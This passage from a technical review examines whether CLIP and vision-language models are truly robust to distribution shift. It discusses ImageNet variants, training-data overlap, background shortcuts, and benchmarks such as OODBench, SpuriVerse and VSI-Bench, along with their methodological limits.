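The largest Perception Encoder averages 86.8% on the five new sets, more than its 85.4% on ImageNet. But the model has fewer wrong answers to choose from on three of the new sets. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A have only 200 classes each, and the ObjectNet score covers only the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. With all 313 ObjectNet classes as options, the model scored 79.0%. The higher average therefore doesn't show that drawings and odd viewpoints are easier for it than ordinary photographs.

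Only ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch have the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, so a plain subtraction makes more sense for them.

| Model | Loss on ImageNetV2, in points | Loss on ImageNet-Sketch, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 11.9 | 51.0 |
| CLIP, best version | 6.1 | 16.0 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 5.2 | 8.9 |

Since 2021, the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to drawings has become much smaller, but the drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 has hardly changed. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNet models predicts 64.4% on ImageNetV2 for CLIP and 74.6% for the largest Perception Encoder. Both models scored nearly 6 points above their predictions, so on ordinary photographs the newer model is no further above the old trend than CLIP was. The prediction for the Perception Encoder is less certain because its ImageNet accuracy is slightly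 beyond the range of the models used to fit the line.

Developers also now use these test sets while designing their models. Bolya and colleagues measured how each change to their training recipe affected accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy over ImageNet and the five new sets. They reported, for example, that adding random cropping, brightness changes and mirror images raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.4 points. The model did not train on the test pictures, but its developers chose settings that worked well on them. DomainBed tested a similar practice, selecting models by their accuracy on the test source, and this raised the average for ordinary training by about 2 points. Such selection therefore probably explains little of the 16-point gain on ObjectNet since CLIP.

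A model described as "zero-shot" can also have been influenced indirectly by the benchmark. *SigLIP 2* (2025) notes that the developers of DFN, a rival model, chose its training images with a filter fine-tuned on ImageNet. Such a model isn't trained on ImageNet labels, but its training images may resemble ImageNet's more than a random sample of web images would.

### Captions, training objective or data

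CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in many ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five possible causes of CLIP's higher scores: the number of training pictures, their sources, the use of text in training, the use of text at test time, and the contrastive objective (the matching task described above).

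To study the effect of text, researchers recovered the original Flickr captions for part of ImageNet. They trained CLIP models on these pictures and captions, and ordinary classifiers on the same pictures with class labels. Both groups used the same pictures because those with captions might differ from the rest of ImageNet. On most of the five new test sets, both groups followed roughly the same trend between ImageNet accuracy and new accuracy, and neither group came close to OpenAI's CLIP.

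Fang and colleagues conclude that more diverse training pictures caused most of the gain, and that the other factors contributed little or nothing. The experiment is good evidence that captions and matching do not produce CLIP's robustness by themselves. They may still matter indirectly, because captions let developers train on hundreds of millions of varied pictures without labelling them by hand.

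*DINOv3* (2025) provides further evidence that a model can do well without text. DINOv3 learns its features from images alone, and a linear classifier trained on ImageNet then uses them. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, it did about as well as the strongest models trained with text, and on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet it came close to Perception Encoder. It also scored 13 points higher than its predecessor, DINOv2, on ObjectNet. But DINOv3 also differs from the models trained with text in size and training data, so this comparison isolates the effect of text much less well than the experiment with ImageNet's captions.

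Bolya and colleagues suggest that training methods matter more for robustness than Fang and colleagues' results imply. They varied the training method while keeping the data fixed at 2.3 billion image-text pairs. Using larger images at the end of training added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.4 points on their robustness average. Doubling the number of texts each image is compared with added 0.6 and 1.1 points, respectively.

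These gains do not show that the recipe raised effective robustness, which is accuracy on new data beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts. Among the stronger models that Taori and colleagues tested, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. So an average that includes ImageNet-A can rise faster than ImageNet accuracy even if a model stays on this trend.

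### Copies, similar pictures and familiar styles

Training data collected from the web may contain the test pictures themselves. CLIP's developers searched its training data for near-copies of pictures from 35 test datasets. Nine of the datasets had none, and the median overlap was 2.2%. They also compared accuracy on each full dataset with accuracy on only the pictures without near-copies. The difference was rarely more than 0.1 points and at most 0.6, so near-copies cannot explain leads of 35 to 50 points.

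A model may benefit from training pictures that resemble the test pictures without being copies. For example, a web collection contains many drawings of roosters, which are very rare in ImageNet. CLIP can read printed text in pictures, but its zero-shot accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST was only 88%, compared with 99.75% for people. OpenAI gives this as an example of poor performance on pictures that the training data did not cover.

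In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested how much CLIP depends on training images that resemble the test images by removing such images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. By their measure of similarity, the remaining collection was no closer to the test sets than ImageNet was.

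A CLIP model trained on the collection after pictures very similar to the test images were removed lost accuracy on some of the test sets, but its overall accuracy stayed high. Very similar pictures are therefore not the main reason for CLIP's scores. However, many drawings remained in the collection, and the model could still learn from them what drawings look like. For example, the deletion might remove a cartoon of a rooster because it resembled a test picture but leave a pencil sketch of a horse.

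In a study published in 2025, the same group removed whole styles from the training data. They divided LAION pictures into natural photographs and renditions, such as paintings and drawings, and trained CLIP models on the photographs alone. These models did much worse on renditions than models trained on both. The researchers conclude that a significant part of CLIP's accuracy comes from having examples of the test style in its training data, and that training on web data only makes models appear to generalise to new styles.

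The two studies suggest that CLIP needs drawings in its training data to recognize drawings, but that these don't have to closely match the test images. The second result is strong evidence that scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch no longer measure performance on an unfamiliar style when a model has trained on unfiltered web data. It is weaker evidence about ObjectNet, whose images are photographs. It also doesn't show that a shortcut caused the models trained on photographs to fail, since they may have had no examples of how artists simplify shapes.

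### Which source counts as home

If the web counts as CLIP's original source of images, measuring its drop in accuracy from its ImageNet score may be a mistake. Suppose two models are equally accurate on a new source, but one was trained on ImageNet and the other on web images. The first may show a larger drop only because training on ImageNet raised its ImageNet score.

| Training pictures | ImageNet test | Web test | New source |
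|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62% | 35% | 50% |
| Web | 55% | 50% | 50% |

The ImageNet model scores 12 points lower than it does on ImageNet, and the web model only 5 points lower, so the web model looks more robust. But the ranking reverses when the scores are compared with those on the web test, because the ImageNet model gains 15 points and the web model gains none.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found such a reversal in real models. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on 15 million Flickr pictures from YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the new source. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the line for the YFCC models was mostly above the line for the ImageNet models. When they plotted it against accuracy on a YFCC test set, the line for the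 ImageNet models was mostly higher. Each group therefore looked more robust when the home test came from the other group's data.

They propose predicting a model's new accuracy from two home tests at once. If x is its accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on a test set from the web collection, the prediction is

logit(predicted accuracy) = a × logit(x) + b × logit(y) + c

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) does the same job as the probit scale. A fit to many models gives the values of a, b and c. The researchers then measure effective robustness against this prediction.

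The next table gives the results for CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION images. The R² values are for all 107 models compared, which also include ImageNet models and models trained on mixtures.

| New source | Effective robustness, ImageNet as home | Effective robustness, both as home | R², ImageNet as home | R², both as home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.42 | −0.03 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
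| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 | 0.849 | 0.906 |

The LAION models' average advantage across the four sets fell from 5.96 points to zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers.

A model's accuracy on web pictures and its accuracy on ImageNet together predict its accuracy on drawings well. If the LAION test set contains drawings, this is unsurprising, because accuracy on that set already partly measures how well a model recognises them. The finding therefore fits the experiments with filtered training data. This does not make CLIP worse at recognising drawings, but its advantage on renditions comes largely from training on a source that includes them.

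Shi and colleagues list several limits of their method. It requires a test set from every model's training source, so it cannot be applied to OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private. It also assumes that the home sources are closer to each other than to the new ones, and they acknowledge that sets such as ImageNet-Sketch may no longer be OOD for web models. They also labelled the web test sets automatically, by matching captions with class names, which may give a model trained on captions an advantage unrelated to the pictures.

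Predicting accuracy from two in-distribution tests did not always remove CLIP models' advantage. When Shi and colleagues applied the fitted prediction to larger OpenCLIP models trained on LAION data, effective robustness fell from 39.8 points to 7.5 on ImageNet-R and from 38.9 to −1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch.

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) keeps ImageNet as the home source because, measured against it, most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust than ordinary classifiers. This choice is reasonable for a developer who wants to know which of two models with equal ImageNet accuracy will do better on drawings, but it can't show whether training on web images taught a model to handle sources not found on the web.

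### Distortions that are rare on the web

Artificial corruptions have the same problem as drawings. ImageNet-C, a widely used test from 2019, adds effects such as blur, noise and compression to ImageNet's pictures. Blurred and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web, so training on LAION already includes many of them.

*LAION-C* (2025) replaces these effects with six distortions designed to be OOD even for models trained on web data. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other small pictures, and others cover it with stickers or geometric shapes. Many current models had great difficulty with the distorted pictures, but the best models matched or outperformed the best of the people who classified them in a laboratory experiment.

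That is a reversal from 2018, when Geirhos and colleagues found networks much less accurate than people on silhouettes and line drawings. The new result is evidence that the best web-trained models can recognise objects under distortions that were probably absent from their training data, which scores on ImageNet-C could not show. But it is weak evidence about whether the models rely on shortcuts. Stickers hide parts of both the object and the background, and the background that remains visible still matches the correct label, so a model could do well by using both.

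### Animals on backgrounds that mislead CLIP

The CounterAnimal dataset (2024) tests how much models rely on backgrounds, using unedited photographs of animals from 45 ImageNet classes. According to *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP models decently classify the part of the dataset that shows animals in their typical habitats, but do significantly worse on the part with unusual backgrounds. The paper that introduced CounterAnimal found that the change of background had much less effect on ImageNet models. On ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, by contrast, CLIP models are the more robust of the two.

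This comparison is unfair because of how they chose the backgrounds. They grouped each animal's photographs by background and picked two groups between which a CLIP model's accuracy fell sharply. In the made-up example below, two models are equally accurate on average and equally sensitive to the background.

| Background | CLIP model | ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 92% | 84% |
| Rock | 84% | 90% |
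| Grass | 76% | 66% |
| Water | 68% | 80% |
| Average | 80% | 80% |

The CLIP model's accuracy drops most on the pair snow and water, where it loses 24 points and the ImageNet model loses 4. The ImageNet model's accuracy drops most on rock and grass, where it loses 24 points and the CLIP model loses 8. Each model looks much less robust on the pair chosen from its own mistakes, as ResNets do on ImageNet-A.

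CLIP models with other designs and training data also lost accuracy, so the drop is not limited to the one model used for the selection. But models trained on similar web images are likely to share some mistakes, so this check does not make the comparison with ImageNet models fair. Researchers could make it fairer by choosing the backgrounds from records of where each animal lives, or by building a second set from an ImageNet model's mistakes and reporting results on both sets.

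It is also uncertain how much of CLIP's own drop comes from the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that a model may be less accurate on the hard pictures for reasons other than reliance on the background, and may be highly accurate on the easy ones without attending to the animal. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that background cues alone cannot explain the gaps for the models it tested. Photographs taken on grass may also show an animal from further away or in a less typical pose than photographs taken on snow.

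Results on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto background photos, are easier to interpret because it was built without CLIP. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports these scores for OpenAI's CLIP.

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

CLIP was 18.2 points less accurate on waterbirds when they were on land than on water, and 8.6 points less accurate on landbirds when they were on water than on land. This pattern indicates that CLIP associates each kind of bird with its usual background, even though it learned from 400 million pictures rather than a small set built to correlate birds with backgrounds. A general tendency to answer "landbird" would not make landbirds harder to recognise on water, and if pictures with water were simply harder, CLIP would also have been less accurate on waterbirds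 there.

Training on text can also introduce errors that classifiers trained on labels avoid. *From What to How* (2025) examined which internal features led CLIP models to assign an ImageNet class with high confidence, and found more than 220 cases in which those features represented something other than that class. Some were familiar visual shortcuts. Others came from words with two meanings, such as "crane" (a bird or a machine), compound names such as "Egyptian cat", or text in the picture.

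The study measured how well each model ranked true pictures of a class above misleading ones. CLIP did better than linear classifiers when the misleading cue was visual, but significantly worse when it was an ambiguous name or written text. Larger CLIP models made fewer of these mistakes. More detailed class descriptions also helped, particularly when the misleading cue was written text.

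## Models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model writes an answer to a question about a picture, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", whereas CLIP assigns a picture to one of the texts that a developer supplies. Many vision-language models join an image encoder and a language model that developers first trained separately. The encoder, often taken from CLIP or a similar model, divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small connecting network converts these lists into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model takes the converted lists and the question as input and produces the answer one word or part of a word at a time. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, combines a CLIP encoder with the language model Llama 3. Developers train other models on text and images together from an early stage.

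The language model in a vision-language model has already learned from text that dogs have four legs, so it can answer a question about how many legs a dog has without counting them in the picture. Shortcuts in a vision-language model can therefore come from text as well as images. The results below are for models released in 2025 or earlier, so they do not show how often models released in 2026 make the same mistakes.

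### OOD tests when the training data are unknown

Researchers can call a test image out-of-distribution only if they know what the model trained on. The developers of GPT-4o and Gemini do not disclose this, and many developers who publish their models describe the training data only roughly. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 models in *OODBench* and found that only 50 had training data that outsiders could check and that included COCO, a popular collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects.

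Lin and colleagues sort test images without using the training data. CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that can match pictures to text, each score how well a picture fits the name of an object that annotators have marked in it. A pair counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model if the model scores it below 0.05 or scores another category higher. Pairs that both models mark as OOD are "hard", and pairs that only one marks are "simple". People then check a sample.

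The justification comes from the matching task that CLIP trains on. For an ideal model, the score of picture x and category c is

score(x, c) = τ × log( p(x, c) / (p(x) × p(c)) ) + b(x)

The fraction compares how often the picture and the category's name appear together to how often they would if they were unrelated. The constant τ sets the scale, and b(x) depends only on the picture. A low score means that text accompanying such pictures rarely mentions the object. Even an ordinary picture can score low, since a caption for a street scene may leave out a parked bicycle.

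The images come from COCO, LVIS (which has finer categories), and two sets of street scenes recorded from cars. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, two for each image-object pair. One asks whether the image contains the object and the other asks whether it does not, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The table shows the accuracy of five of the ten models tested.

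| Model | ID | Simple OOD | Hard OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| InternVL2.5 | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |

All ten models lost between 21 and 34 points on the hard pairs. These scores depend on more than whether a model recognizes the objects. When asked whether the image contained the hard objects, LLaVA-NeXT answered "yes" for only 41% of them. Its overall accuracy implies that it correctly answered "no" to about 85% of the negated questions. It therefore gave contradictory answers, "no" to both questions, for at least 43% of the pairs. A model that consistently overlooked an object would get both questions wrong.

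Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard pairs by about 10 points but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the ID pairs from 92.0% to 78.1%.

### Unfamiliar images or difficult ones

OODBench draws its ID and OOD pairs from the same four image collections, whereas the hospital and wildlife benchmarks change the source of the images. One picture can supply both kinds of pair. As published, the sorting rule lets at most one category per picture count as ID, because only one can have the highest score. A street scene with a car, a bus and a cyclist would then contain at least two OOD objects, however ordinary they looked.

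Lin and colleagues offer evidence that the pairs are nevertheless outside what the models learned. They applied their rule to COCO's training pictures and checked whether the text used to train the 50 open models mentioned the objects sorted as OOD. For 49 of the models, they estimate that the text mentioned the object in at most 5% of the pairs. Missing text could plausibly explain why a model is weak on these objects, but it does not show that the pictures were unfamiliar, because the models had trained on them. The team also found that the OOD pairs from COCO's training and validation pictures were statistically equivalent. By the definition used for the earlier benchmarks, that makes the validation pictures in-distribution for these 50 models.

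The argument about GPT-4o and Gemini is based on their accuracy falling by about as much as that of open models. But their accuracy would also fall this way if the pictures were simply harder.

The team tested the alternative directly by collecting COCO objects that were hard for an object detector. Nine models lost 6 to 33 points on these objects, compared with 12 to 28 points on the hard OOD pairs. Models that lost more on one set tended to lose less on the other (correlation −0.65 across the nine). Only 206 of the 5,079 hard OOD pairs from COCO, about 4%, were also in the set chosen with the detector.

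These results show that OODBench and the detector select different objects, but OODBench's objects may also be merely difficult, in a different way. For example, a detector may do poorly on a blurred object in the middle of a picture, while CLIP may give a low score to a sharp but small object at the edge. Replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other matching models changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points for the four models tested, so the losses do not come from one scoring model's peculiar mistakes. They are better described as losses on inconspicuous or unusual-looking objects than as ID–OOD gaps. Comparing ID and OOD objects of similar size, position and visibility would show whether anything else contributes.

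### Errors traced to a misleading cue

Unlike OODBench, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) identifies cues that mislead models, starting from actual mistakes. GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. The researchers asked GPT-4o which features of each image might have misled it, then reviewed its suggestions by hand and kept 194 cases. In one kind of case, a person holding an umbrella leads a model to answer that it is raining, although the sun is visible.

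For each case, an image generator produced ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept a case if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 cases, each with the original picture and the ten generated ones that contain the cue.

Adding and removing the cue is a much stronger test than inspecting mistakes, but ten pictures is a small sample. A model that was right half the time with or without the cue would show a drop of 30 points in 13% of cases by chance. With three such models, about a third of the cases would pass by chance. 64% passed, so most of the effects are probably real, but some of the 124 cases may be due to chance.

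| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |

All 15 models in the study did worse than guessing on the original pictures. GPT-4o's score is not very informative, because the researchers chose pictures that it had got wrong. The other models' low scores show that they made many of the same mistakes. Ordinary questions are an imperfect comparison, since they may be easier for reasons unrelated to the cue. Some of the mistakes, such as taking a mannequin for a real person, are also hard to call shortcuts.

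### Warnings and fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues tried two prompts on three of the models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures from 16% to 25% and did not help the other two. In the second prompt, they warned the model that the image might contain misleading features and asked it to describe those features and answer without using them. This raised accuracy by 14 to 26 points, to between 42% and 52%, and changed accuracy on ordinary questions by at most about 2 points.

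Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers trained two models on some of the cases and tested them on cases with other cues.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, new cues | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, new cues | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original pictures | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
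| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The researchers suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring distracting cues and attending to the whole scene. They take the drop in performance on ordinary questions as a sign that the models had relied on shortcuts to answer them.

A less favourable explanation is that the model learns another shortcut, which is to avoid whichever answer seems most obvious. It could learn this because the tempting answer is wrong in every generated picture used for fine-tuning. The shortcut would work on new cues but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The obvious answer is more often correct when the generated pictures lack the cue, so training on those versions as well would help to separate the two explanations.

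### Counting the parts of altered objects

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested whether models take the shortcut of recognising a familiar object and giving its usual number of parts. They made 1,392 images, most showing something familiar with a small change, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The questions were neutral, for example "Count the legs of this animal."

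The five main models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question correctly on a sample of unaltered images. The table gives their average accuracy on the benchmark.

| Subject | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Car and shoe logos | Different number of stripes, circles or other parts | 6.1% |
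| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Grids of dots or tally marks | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | Original, or altered to reverse the answer | 50.9% |

The overall average was 17.1%. It would be 11.4% without the optical illusions, where the answer is yes or no and guessing gives 50%.

The wrong answers are strong evidence of a shortcut, because 75.7% of all answers were the ones that prior knowledge or the surrounding pattern would suggest. Low accuracy alone could mean that the models count badly, but a model that simply miscounted a dog's five legs would sometimes say six. The test also did not choose images because models had got them wrong.

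Removing or changing the background raised accuracy to 38.1% and lowered the share of expected answers to 35.1%. The share of expected answers fell by 41 points while accuracy rose by 21, so about half of the lost expected answers were replaced by other wrong answers. The models therefore also have trouble counting, which the shortcut had partly hidden.

Vo and colleagues also report that a linear classifier could determine the number of legs from image encoders' features with 95.3% accuracy. They conclude that the encoder captures the extra leg but the language model overrides it. This is plausible, but an image generator had added the legs, so the classifier might have detected traces of the editing instead.

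Telling the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image helped marginally, and showing them examples of altered objects did not help. On some of the questions, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to about 40%, then fell as the reasoning got longer still. Models trained specifically to count, such as Molmo and Moondream, averaged 36.0%, which suggests that suitable training reduces the problem. The most recent models in the study, GPT-5 and Grok-4, both from 2025, did about as badly as the main five.

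### Guessing the answer from the question

A model must at least recognise a dog to say that it has four legs, but it can answer some questions without any image. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two ways a model can do this. It may already know the answer, as with the usual height of a refrigerator, or it may have learned which answers are common in a benchmark. In VSI-Bench, a set of questions about distances, sizes and numbers of objects in videos of rooms, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2".

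The second kind is a shortcut that a random split cannot expose. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates but with different rooms, then tested it with and without the videos. The scores combine accuracy on multiple-choice questions with a measure of how close the numerical answers were.

| Test questions and training | With video | Without video | Difference |
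|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| All questions, after fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Filtered questions, before fine-tuning | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Filtered questions, after fine-tuning | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Across all the questions, fine-tuning added 20.4 points with video and 18.8 without it. Most of the apparent progress in spatial understanding could therefore have come from the text. The similar gains do not prove this, since the model with video may have learned to use it while the model without video learned to guess from the text.

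Brown and colleagues recommend that designers search for patterns that let a model answer without the images before releasing a benchmark. They divide the test questions into five parts, train a language model on the text and answers of four parts, and test it on the fifth, without images. They repeat this until each part has been tested, so every question has a score from a model that did not train on it. On VSI-Bench, this training raised the language model's average score from 24.7 to 42.7, and on CV-Bench, which uses still images, from 47.3 to 60.3.

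On MMMU, whose questions require specialist knowledge, it made almost no difference (34.2 before, 33.6 after). Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably by using knowledge it already had. Testing without images and searching for learnable patterns can therefore give opposite impressions of the same benchmark.

The researchers filtered VSI-Bench with rules that removed 54% of the questions, mainly those with predictable answers. The fine-tuned model then scored 16.7 points higher with video than without, compared with 12.4 points when the same number of questions was removed at random. The filter also changed the mix of questions. It removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.
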